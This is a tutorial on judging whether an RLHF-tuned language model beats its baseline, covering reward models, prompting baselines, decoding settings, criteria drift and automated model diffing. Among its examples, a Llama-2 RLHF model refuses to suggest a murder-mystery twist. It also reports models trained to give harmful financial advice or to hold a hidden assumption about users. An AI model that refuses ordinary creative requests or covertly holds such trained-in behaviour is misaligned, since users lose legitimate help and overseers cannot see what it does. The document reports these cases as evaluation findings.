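# Judging whether an RLHF-tuned language model is better: reading its responses versus automatic metrics

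## The tuned model, the baseline and the prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that score well on a reward learned from human preferences. Companies use it, or one of its descendants, to turn a model that continues text into an assistant that responds to requests. After training, evaluators have to judge whether the tuned model is better than the one it came from. Most requests, such as those for a cover letter or a bedtime story, have no single correct response to check against.

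An evaluator can compare the two models in three ways. She can read their responses to the same prompts side by side. She can show such pairs to raters who don't know which model wrote which, and count how often they prefer the new one. Or she can compute a score by comparing responses with a reference text, marking them against known answers, or using another model to judge them. Reading reveals faults that nobody thought to count, but she needs counts to know how often the new model does better, and those usually don't explain why. Computed scores are cheap, but only as good as the formula or model behind them. Whichever method she uses, she first has to choose a baseline model, the prompts, the settings and the standard for judging.

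### How a base model becomes a tuned model

In pre-training, a base model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This training does not distinguish questions to be answered from passages to be continued. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers new to the subject, shows responses from a small base model and its instruction-trained counterpart side by side. The base model continues writing the instruction, while the instruction-trained model answers it.

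*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe for turning a base model into a tuned one. The OpenAI team started from GPT-3 base models in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and named the tuned models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors provided the human feedback.

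The contractors first wrote example responses, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produced the SFT model.

Next the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in a dataset of about 33,000. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, each consisting of the prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Four responses therefore give 6 pairs, and nine give 36. Lambert warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "chosen" means only that a response was better than the other one in its pair, and that both may be wrong.

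From these pairs the team trained a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number r(x, y). For each pair, with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the training tries to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference between two scores is therefore the log odds that a rater prefers the first response. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, a difference of 1 predicts that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response, and 2 predicts 88%. Only the differences matter, because adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction.

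Then came the reinforcement learning. The model, starting as a copy of the SFT model, wrote responses to prompts from a third set of about 31,000. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the weights so that high-scoring responses became more likely. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the raters, and a model that trains against it for long enough will find responses that it overrates. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the SFT model:

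adjusted reward = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gives to the same response, and β sets the price of drifting. Averaged over the responses that the model in training actually writes, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models:

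KL(π ‖ π_SFT) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

Suppose only two responses to a prompt are possible. The SFT model gives the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8, and training reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence is then 0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83 with natural logarithms. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts 0.083 from the average reward, so training favors the change only if it raises the average reward model score by more than that. The divergence would be zero if training had changed nothing. A large value means that the model has moved far from the SFT model, whether towards better responses or worse ones.

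PPO is no longer the usual choice. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) names direct preference optimization (DPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as the standard methods of recent years. DPO trains on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and GRPO scores several responses to the same prompt against each other. The evaluator's problem is the same whichever method was used.

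### Choosing what to compare with

A tuned model is better only relative to some baseline. The InstructGPT results show how much the choice of baseline matters, because the team compared the model with several. The percentages below are the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, with the margins the team reported. The section on blinded tests explains how to compute such a win rate and its margin.

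| Baseline | What the developer learns | InstructGPT's result (2022) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw base model | Does tuning of any kind help? | 85 ± 3% |
| Base model with a good prompt | Does tuning beat prompting? | 71 ± 4% |
| SFT model | Does the RLHF stage add anything? | 73.4 ± 2% |
| Previous release | Should this model replace the one in use? | Not among its baselines |

The raw base model is easy to beat. When the researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments and no story. Some part of the 85% must come from cases like this, where one model attempted the task and the other didn't. In InstructGPT's best-known result, raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter tuned model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that the preference held when they gave GPT-3 a helpful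 prompt. On prompts from OpenAI's customers at the time, feedback training improved raters' opinion of the responses more than a hundredfold increase in size did, but this doesn't mean that the small model knew as much as the large one.

Recent base models may also be different baselines from older ones. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that the training data of recent base models such as Llama or Mistral may include other language models' outputs, and compares an older OpenAI base model to the uncontaminated steel made before the first atomic tests. If a new base model has already learned from some assistant-like text, tuning has less to add, and a win rate over that model isn't comparable with one from 2022.

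To isolate the effect of RLHF, the developer compares the tuned model with the SFT model from which reinforcement learning started. Outsiders can rarely do this because they don't usually get the intermediate versions. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) calls OLMo a notable exception. This open model family is available as a base model and after each of three further training stages.

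The SFT model was a stronger opponent than the prompted base model, although their overlapping figures in the table (71 ± 4 for the prompted base model and 73.4 ± 2 for the SFT model) could suggest they were about equal. The team also measured every model against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. From worst to best, the order was GPT-3, prompted GPT-3, the SFT model and InstructGPT. Any ranking of several baselines should likewise use one fixed opponent.

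The previous release is the baseline that matters for shipping, and none of the other three can replace it. A new model can beat its own SFT model 70% of the time and still lose to the version customers already have, if this year's SFT model started out weaker than last year's. Lambert describes how companies have users compare versions directly in an application, which shows two responses and records which one the user picks. In his example, the responses came from two test versions of ChatGPT and were very close in content, which is normal for neighbouring releases and makes the choices noisy.

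### How far a prompt can go

Prompting takes very little effort compared with training, so a tuned model that can't beat a well-prompted base model wasn't worth training. The comparison therefore depends on how good the prompt is. The InstructGPT team put far more work into training than into the baseline's prompt. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for a short passage to put before the user's request, and the team kept the one whose responses scored highest on the reward model.

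Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) prompted base models more carefully in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Their method, URIAL, puts a fixed 1,011-token text before every request. The text contains general instructions and three sample questions with carefully styled answers, each with a friendly opening, full detail and a closing remark. They compared the base models' responses with those of tuned versions of the same models, using GPT-4 and ChatGPT to score six qualities from 1 to 5. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 base model averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, while its RLHF version averaged 4.67. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, the RLHF version averaged 4.47 and the base model with URIAL averaged 4.33.

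Human raters also compared the two large models on 100 sampled prompts. They preferred the prompted base model in 16.5% of comparisons and the RLHF model in 8.4%, and called the other 75.1% ties. Counting a tie as half a win gives the RLHF model a win rate of about 46% (8.4 + 37.55). Because there were so many ties, the result is good evidence that the gap was small on such requests, but it is poor evidence that prompting was ahead.

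Lin and colleagues also went through the tuned model's responses and checked, at each token, what the base model would have written next. The base model's first choice was the same token at 77.7% of positions, and the token was among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly expressed style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". They took this as support for the view that tuning mainly teaches a manner of speaking and that the base model already had the knowledge.

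The count is sound, but a small share of tokens can account for much of the quality. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows this for a related kind of training, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The researchers let a base model write and substituted the trained model's preferred token only where the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Changing one token may also change everything after it, as when a response opens with "Sorry" instead of "Here".

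The prompted base model has also done worse on later tests. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups that a GPT-4 judge marks out of 10. On the large Llama-2, the prompted base model nearly tied with the tuned one, scoring 7.11 to its 7.20. On the large Llama-3, the prompted base model scored 6.40 and the tuned model 8.74. On GPT-4, whose base model OpenAI let the researchers use, the scores were 6.50 and 8.99. Much of the gap came from the follow-up questions. The prompted GPT-4 base model scored 7.96 on first questions and 5.04 on follow-ups, while the released GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. URIAL's samples contain no follow-ups, so the researchers added some. This raised a small Llama-3.1 model's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's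 7.73.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts and training by how many bits of added material, whether a prompt, training examples or new weights, it takes to bring a model to a given score. Prompts were the smallest additions and brought modest gains. The best result they could get from the pre-trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, was 58.4% on school mathematics problems and 49.6% on instructions that a program can check. The fully post-trained version reached 82.8% and 70.5%. The post-trained models also came close to their best with around a kilobyte of added material, while a pre-trained Olmo3 model needed about 600 kilobytes for mathematics and 3 megabytes for instructions. However, the post-training data included the training sets of both tasks, which Vergara-Browne and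 colleagues say could explain part of the effect.

This evidence suggests that careful prompts could match tuning for single requests on some 2023 models, but have mostly trailed it since. The tuned models had usually been through supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF, so comparing them with URIAL can't show how much of their lead is due to RLHF. The comparison is still worth running, and a team that reports it should also report how long someone worked on the prompt.

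### Prompts from the intended use

A win rate applies only to the kind of prompts used to measure it. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's public test page. They capped each user at 200 prompts and split the data by user, so no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. In a sample that the contractors sorted by use, 45.6% of prompts asked the model to generate text and 11.2% were for brainstorming. About 18% were classification and question answering, the main tasks in public test sets because a computer can grade them.

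The team also trained versions of GPT-3 on two large collections of public test tasks, FLAN and T0. On the customers' prompts, raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, and both versions did slightly worse than the SFT model. The order might well have been different if the team had drawn its prompts from the public collections.

These customers had been writing for early versions of InstructGPT, so their prompts took the form of instructions, which favours a tuned model over a base model. The researchers noticed this and repeated the test on prompts that other customers had written for GPT-3. The results changed little, though the largest tuned models did slightly worse. The raters also had to guess what the customers wanted because they hadn't written the prompts themselves, and the researchers couldn't fix this.

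An evaluator with no customers yet has to write prompts that resemble the requests she expects, in roughly the same proportions, including vague and badly typed ones. She should keep the prompts out of the training data and finalize the list before she sees any responses.

### Matching the settings

A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and a separate rule picks one. At temperature 0, the rule always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. At temperature 1, it samples a token in proportion to the probabilities. Top-p excludes the least likely tokens before sampling, and a repetition penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared.

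These choices can look like training effects. Zhao and colleagues varied them for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. At temperature 0, with a repetition penalty, the base model scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples in its prompt at all, close to the 7.00 it reached with URIAL. Other settings hurt it badly, while the tuned version hardly moved. Someone who ran both models at temperature 1 would credit the tuning with a gain that a change of temperature gives for nothing. (If the product has to run at temperature 1, the steadiness is a real benefit, and the evaluator should say that this is the benefit.)

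Greedy decoding is not a safe default either. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports accuracy under both decoding rules for the same trained models. The averages were within 1.7 points of each other for models based on Qwen2.5-Math, but differed by 12 to 18 points for those based on a distilled DeepSeek model, because greedy decoding made the models repeat themselves endlessly.

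Some published papers have overstated the gains from training because they measured the baseline badly. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, examines seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most of them reported a score for the starting model well below what others had measured for the same model. Using the right answer format, the recommended temperature and a few examples in the prompt would have given the starting model much of the claimed improvement. In several cases, the trained model did worse than the properly measured starting model.

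*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave each base model the same prompts as its trained counterpart, for fairness. But the trained model was trained on that format, which may be new to the base model. Lin and colleagues decoded every model greedily but added a repetition penalty for the base models alone, to stop them from looping. Either design is defensible. For two releases of the same assistant, the obvious choice is to use the product's settings for both. When the comparison is with a base model, it is fairer to give each model its best settings, chosen on prompts that the test doesn't use, and to report the result with identical settings as well.

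The system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before the user's message, needs the same care. Lin and colleagues ran the large Llama-2 RLHF model with its recommended system prompt, which emphasizes avoiding harmful content. When asked for a good twist in a murder mystery, the model declined to promote illegal activities and proposed a scavenger hunt. The fault may lie in the tuning or in the system prompt, and Lin and colleagues note that such prompts can make a model more cautious. Even one line of framing can change how much difference tuning makes. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared an OLMo base model with its tuned version on 20 items. Tuning raised the refusal rate by 33.6 percentage points when the prompt described an internal safety evaluation, and by 18.6 when it described real deployment. The pilot was small, so the exact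 figures may not hold up. Still, a test of how a model behaves with customers should use the customers' framing.

### Deciding in advance what counts as better

Tuning makes a model worse for some purposes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared how well base models and their tuned versions predict people's behavior, and the base model did better in almost every direct comparison. A psychologist who wants simulated participants and a company that wants a help desk would correctly rank the same two models in opposite orders.

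Even for a single purpose, "better" covers at least five things: whether the response is correct, does what the request asked, is useful to the person who asked, has a suitable tone, and is safe. In ordinary cases, one response can be better on some of these and worse on others. Suppose a user asks, "In 20 words or fewer, can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" Response A is "Yes, ibuprofen is an ordinary painkiller and does not interfere with blood pressure tablets." Response B is "Check with a pharmacist first. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make several common blood pressure medicines work less well, and with some of them it can strain the kidneys. Paracetamol is often the safer choice for occasional pain."

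A follows the request better because it has 14 words and B has 39. B wins on correctness, because A's claim is false, and also on safety. A rater giving one overall verdict must weigh a broken word limit against a false medical claim, and two careful raters with no guidance may weigh them differently. If the evaluator sets the weights after seeing which model wrote which response, she can choose weights that make the model she prefers win.

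The same reversal happens in averages. In Lin and colleagues' evaluation of the small Llama-2, the prompted base model scored higher on helpfulness (4.22 to 4.10) and the RLHF model scored higher on safety (5.00 to 4.29). Ouyang and colleagues had their raters give each response an overall score from 1 to 7 and answer eleven yes-or-no questions, including whether it followed the stated constraints and whether it made up facts. These answers showed, as an overall preference could not, that InstructGPT made up information in 21% of responses to tasks such as summarization, where everything should come from the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

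They also had to decide which criteria should take priority when they conflicted. They told raters to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The evaluation therefore used a somewhat different standard from the training data. They were open about this choice and explained that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. An evaluator can follow their example by writing down the order of priority before the first response comes in. For the ibuprofen question, this could be a single line saying that a response with a false statement about health loses, whatever its length.

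## Reading responses side by side

Once the evaluator has settled the baseline, the prompts and the priorities, she can start reading. Reading is valuable because she doesn't have to decide beforehand what to look for. She can record a broken word limit, a false claim about ibuprofen and a joke in a reply to a bereaved customer in the same notes. She may also notice that something seems off before she can say what it is, as some of OpenAI's expert testers did with a 2025 update to GPT-4o. But she can read only a small number of responses, and her standards will shift as she reads, so she needs a procedure.

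### From notes to counts

Suppose the evaluator works for an online shop and wants to know how RLHF changed its help-desk model. She has 200 customer questions, each with one response from the SFT model and one from the RLHF model. She sets 120 questions aside unread and reads the response pairs for the other 80.

A colleague or a short script removes the model names, randomly assigns the responses in each pair to left and right, and keeps a record of which model wrote each response. For each pair, the evaluator describes the differences in ordinary words before she writes which response she prefers. If she writes her preference first, she may use the notes to defend it. Her notes might say "left apologizes twice before saying anything useful" or "right gives a phone number, is it real?"

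After reading 80 pairs, the evaluator sorts her notes into named differences that someone else could check, such as "apologizes before answering" rather than "better tone." She finishes sorting before anyone opens the key showing which model wrote each response, because otherwise she may name one model's faults and overlook the other's. She then goes through the pairs again and records, for each difference, whether the left response shows it more, the right one does, or neither. When she opens the key and counts, she might find early apologies in 30 pairs, with the tuned model apologizing in 27 of them, and invented phone numbers in six pairs, all from the tuned model.

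These counts overstate the evidence for the differences, because they come from the same pairs in which she noticed them. Suppose her list has 20 differences, each found in six pairs, and the two models are equally prone to all of them. The chance that all six cases of a given difference come from the same model is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 1 in 32. If the differences are independent, the chance of this for at least one of the 20 is 1 − (31/32)^20, or about 47%. A count of six to zero is therefore weak evidence when it is the most lopsided result on a long list.

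That is why she set 120 questions aside. On these she checks only the differences she has already named, or better, asks someone who hasn't seen the key to do it. If apologies turn up in 45 of the new pairs and 40 of them come from the tuned model, the difference is real. If invented phone numbers turn up in only four, two from each model, the earlier count may have been luck. Four cases are too few to tell, so she should write more questions that call for a phone number.

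### Criteria that change during reading

Reading responses will change an evaluator's criteria, however carefully she wrote them down. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine people who build products with language models. GPT-3.5 had to pick up to three well-known names out of a tweet and describe each in a sentence. The participants gave each response a thumbs up or a thumbs down while developing a set of automatic checks.

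Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad response they hadn't foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any response in which the model extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing more responses, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to a response that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

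Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade responses, but grading is also how they work out what their criteria are. They doubt that a longer session would have prevented the drift, because participants were adapting their criteria to this particular model's responses. The study had only nine participants, in sessions of about an hour, so it can't show how common the problem is, though people who have graded essays will probably recognize it.

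The participants were grading one model's responses, but when a reader compares two models, a change of criteria can decide the result. Suppose the tuned model exceeds a 20-word limit in half its responses, usually by a few words, and the SFT model does so in a tenth. A reader who decides that "about 20 words" is close enough then excuses the tuned model five times as often as the SFT model. She may be right about what customers want, but if she knows which model is which, neither she nor anyone else can tell whether she relaxed the limit for that reason or because she favored the tuned model.

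The evaluator can't prevent the drift, but she can confine most of it to a practice round. One participant in the study thought that everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The evaluator can use her first 20 pairs for practice, revise her criteria as often as she likes, and then fix them. If a later response forces another change, she should regrade everything under the new rule, as Shankar and colleagues suggest, and report the verdict under both rules. She should keep the order of priority she wrote before reading. For example, finding false statements about health in many responses is no reason to change the rule that a response containing one loses.

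Raters' standards can also change when the written criteria do not. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Unknown to the participants, one idea appeared in both rounds. Its ratings rose by an average of 0.44 points on a 0–10 scale, which could have been chance (the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings changed much more. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise.

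The drift mattered because the team had used the first round's ratings to choose better AI-generated ideas for the second. The chosen ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once the team corrected for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. An evaluator who compares today's scores for a new model with last month's scores for the old one could make the same mistake.

Side-by-side reading partly protects against shifts in the reader's mood, because a generous mood helps both responses. It doesn't protect against a change in what she cares about most, although Zhang and colleagues found that the weight their participants gave to criteria such as originality and clarity stayed fairly stable. She can check her consistency by having her colleague slip five or ten pairs back into the pile later, with the sides swapped. If she reverses herself on four out of ten, a small lead for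 either model is weak evidence that it is better.

### Different users, different winners

Many people already compare models by trying them on their own work and seeing which they like, a habit called vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited on social media. It found that 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When judging responses, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at fit with their own workflow. These percentages are for enthusiasts, since nearly all the volunteers had technical backgrounds and 92% used AI tools daily.

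The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They used the two sources to define vibe-testing as adapting both the prompts given to a model and the criteria for judging its responses. For example, a cook might adapt the prompt by asking for an explanation of neural networks in kitchen terms, then adapt the criteria by marking a response down for being exhausting to read.

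To see how much this matters, Itzhak and colleagues took 100 short programming problems from a public test set and described four imaginary users. A language model rewrote each problem as each user might have phrased it. As a control, they also used neutral rewordings with nothing about the user. The table shows the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from the same company.

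| Imagined user | Original problem | Neutral rewording | Rewritten for this user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

In the first column, the problems and the two models are the same for all four users, and only the criteria differ. Depending on the user, GPT-5.1 ranges from losing nearly every comparison to winning nearly every one. The beginner's profile gave the most weight to clarity and a human-like manner, and the developer's to workflow fit. GPT-5.1 often gave a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor. Correctness came first in the scoring, so these preferences decided the result only when both programs passed the tests or both failed. Rewriting the prompts then reversed the result for the beginner and the intermediate learner,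 while neutral rewording changed almost nothing.

However, no beginners or developers took part, so the results don't show what they would have preferred. Instead, LLM judges chose between responses according to each user's profile. As a check, six graduate students made the same kind of choice for 32 comparisons between other pairs of models. They agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original problems, though the researchers had selected cases on which at least two judges already agreed. Agreement was low on the rewritten problems, but there were only eight of them. The evidence that criteria can reverse a verdict is therefore stronger than the evidence that personalized prompts can.

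The shop's evaluator should write down which customers she is judging the responses for. She probably knows the product far better than they do, so an explanation that bores her may be what they need. If the shop serves two very different groups, she should read the responses separately for each and report two results.

### Automated help with reading

Language models can also note differences between responses, across far more pairs than a person would read. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) follows much the same procedure as a human reader. GPT-4o looks at a few pairs at a time and proposes differences, each as a scale such as formal to friendly. Two cheaper models then judge which response in each pair is further along each scale. They judge every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a judge's answer counts as a tie if it depends on the order. Finally, GPT-4o looks for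 new differences in pairs whose responses the existing scales failed to tell apart.

If ν is +1 when model A's response is higher on a scale, −1 when it is lower and 0 for a tie, the separability score of that scale is its average over all the pairs in the dataset D:

separability = (1/|D|) Σ ν

The system discards scales with a score too close to zero, and scales on which the two judges barely agree.

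Dunlap and colleagues applied VibeCheck to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models. Llama-3-70B did about as well there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it trailed them on standard benchmarks. On VibeCheck's scales, Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. All three traits were correlated with winning votes, but they may not have caused them. Together, the scales identified which model had written a response with 80% accuracy and predicted which response people preferred with 61% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A ready-made list of ten common differences predicted preferences about as well.

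The 80% figure also suggests that hiding the models' names may not keep the comparison blind. If a few style traits identify a model that often, a human reader will learn to recognize it too. On mathematics problems, VibeCheck's scales distinguished GPT-4o from a large Llama model 97% of the time. When one of the models is a raw base model, the evaluator may be able to tell which is which after one pair. She can write down her guess for each pair and check her guesses against the key afterward. If she was nearly always right, a fresh reader should do the final check.

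Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with those of an earlier study in which 200 annotators described how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, including ChatGPT's formality, length and caution, but it missed that ChatGPT made up facts, which for many purposes would be the most important difference. VibeCheck can also give different results when it is run again.

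Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a similar pipeline on models whose differences they partly knew in advance. Model diffing means searching for systematic differences between two models. They collected responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the pipeline then worked in four steps:

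1. A language model listed the differences between the two responses to each prompt.
2. The pipeline grouped similar differences, after replacing the labels "Model A" and "Model B" with a neutral placeholder. "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" therefore landed in the same group.
3. A language model summarized each group as a single hypothesis, such as "gives short and concise answers".
4. The pipeline assigned the hypothesis to the model that most of the notes had named, and dropped it if that model accounted for less than 65% of them.

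An LLM judge then checked each hypothesis h on 500 new prompts. Let J be 1 if the behavior appeared more strongly in the response of the expected model, −1 if it appeared more strongly in the other, and 0 if the judge found no difference. With n pairs, the two measures are:

frequency = (number of pairs with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J ≠ 0)

The shop's evaluator can apply these formulas to her own counts. Early apologies appeared in 45 of her 120 new pairs and came from the tuned model in 40 of those, so the frequency is 37.5% and the accuracy is 89%.

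How often a behavior appears and how often it points to the right model are worth keeping separate. Kempf and colleagues compare a behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always points to the right model with one that appears in every pair and points to the right model 55% of the time. For both, subtracting the wrong-way cases from the right-way cases leaves 10% of all pairs. VibeCheck's separability score, a similar average, would also treat them as equal. But the first could be a rare and serious fault, and the second a stylistic tendency that hardly anyone would notice.

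One of their test models was a small Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The pipeline reported that it gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice, with an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4%. On 500 prompts, that is 17 cases out of 17, a result that would still occur about one time in twenty if the true accuracy were only 84%. The pipeline also reported that the model's responses had become much shorter, and the researchers confirmed this by counting tokens. Responses averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 before the fine-tuning. Unlike VibeCheck in its test against human readers, this pipeline did flag made-up facts in responses, though with an accuracy of only 71%.

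They then compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With the pipeline, they found that the newer preview version used more tables, and a direct count showed a rise from 0.7% of responses to 13.9%. A rival method, which compares the internal features that the responses activate in another model, detected the same difference but described it as more pipe and hyphen characters. Overall, the two methods did about equally well.

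Both methods failed on a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. Only side effects were found, such as shorter and more repetitive responses. The training had worked, since the assumption showed when someone asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Kempf and colleagues drew 200 responses to each of these from the original and the fine-tuned model. Both assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Reading the same responses more carefully would hardly have helped, because the evaluator needs prompts that could bring out a suspected fault.

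None of these experiments compared a model before and after RLHF, so they show how well automated reading works but not what RLHF does. They also depend on LLM judges, whose reliability a later section examines. It makes sense to let the program suggest differences and have a person confirm the important ones by reading the responses or, as with the tables, by counting.

### How many responses to read

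The harmful advice in 3.4% of responses is the kind of fault that a product team would badly want to know about. Whether a human reader would meet it depends on how many responses she reads. If a fault appears in a share p of responses, independently of each other, the chance that at least one of n responses shows it is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model gives harmful advice in 3.4% of its responses, an evaluator who reads 20 responses has a 50% chance (1 − 0.966^20) of seeing at least one case. The chance rises to 82% with 50 responses, and she needs to read 87 to reach 95%.

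If a fault appears in a small fraction p of responses, a reader needs about 3/p responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A fault in 1% of responses takes about 300, and one in 0.1% takes about 3,000, which is more than a person can read carefully. If she reads 50 responses and finds no harmful advice, she can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 6%.

Even this assumes that she recognizes the fault every time she sees it. If she catches only half the cases, the effective rate is 1.7% and she needs to read 175 responses instead of 87. She may also dismiss a single case as bad luck, since people usually don't suspect a pattern until they see a second. If she recognizes every case, the chance of seeing two or more in 50 responses is still only 51%.

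Readers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a model over one bad response. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people new to writing prompts threw out potentially good prompts after a single failure. One awful response in 20 is compatible with a fault rate of either 1% or 20%, so it justifies collecting more responses of the same kind rather than rejecting the model.

The 3.4% is an average over whatever WildChat users happened to ask. A model may give bad advice in a large share of conversations about money and in none about cooking. Reading 30 responses to questions about savings and debt would then reveal more than reading 100 drawn at random. The evaluator should exclude these extra prompts from any estimate of how often customers will encounter a fault, because they were chosen to provoke one.

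### Faults that a pair of responses does not show

Readers can miss factual errors because a made-up reference looks like a real one and a wrong dose looks like a right one. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people evaluating language models' responses relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and merged several criteria into a few overall impressions. A whole panel of raters can believe such errors, as a later section shows. To guard against this, an evaluator can check the factual claims separately against a source before she decides which response she prefers. This is slow, so she might do it for every fourth pair and for every response about health or money.

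Other changes may not show up in the responses, at least not on the prompts she tries. If she has access to both models, she can look for them in the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run the original and the fine-tuned model over ordinary text and subtract one set of logits from the other. At each position they list the tokens whose scores rose most, then count which tokens make the list most often. After fine-tuning on documents about baking, for example, "cake" may score higher even where the text has nothing to do with food. On models with deliberately planted biases, the method identified more than a third of the biases without any prompts aimed at them. She can't tell from the list of words whether the tuned model is worse, but it suggests which prompts to try next.

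Loss of variety is even harder to see when comparing a pair of responses. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured it by sampling several responses to each prompt from models after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. The RLHF models did better on prompts unlike those in their training data, but their responses to the same prompt were much more alike. By some measures, their responses to different prompts were also more alike.

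Comparing one response from each model side by side misses a loss of variety. Suppose an SFT model asked for a bedtime story chooses evenly among ten plots, but after RLHF 80% of its stories are about a lost rabbit finding its way home. An evaluator who reads one story from each model prefers the rabbit story because it is charming, as would most parents. If she reads five stories from each instead, there is a 74% chance that at least four of the tuned model's stories use the rabbit plot. The chance that the SFT model repeats any plot that often is less than 1%.

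A newer model isn't necessarily more repetitive than an older one. Kempf and colleagues drew 20 continuations of a half-finished reply about a faulty computer mouse from each of two Gemini versions. The older version opened 18 of its continuations with a nearly identical heading, while the newer preview varied its wording. Reading only one continuation from each version would not have revealed this repetition. The comparison used a single prompt, and the researchers don't attribute the difference to RLHF.

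An evaluator can easily check how much a model's responses vary during any reading session. For each of about ten open-ended prompts, she draws five or more responses from each model at the temperature the product will use, and reads each model's set together. Whether variation is desirable depends on the purpose she wrote down at the start. A help desk should give the same refund policy every time, but a child who asks for a story every night will want different ones.

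## Counting preferences in a blinded test

After reading the responses, the shop's evaluator knows what RLHF changed in her help-desk model, but not how often customers would prefer the tuned version. To find out, she has to collect many preferences from people who don't know which model wrote which response, then estimate how much the total could have varied by chance.

### Setting up the test

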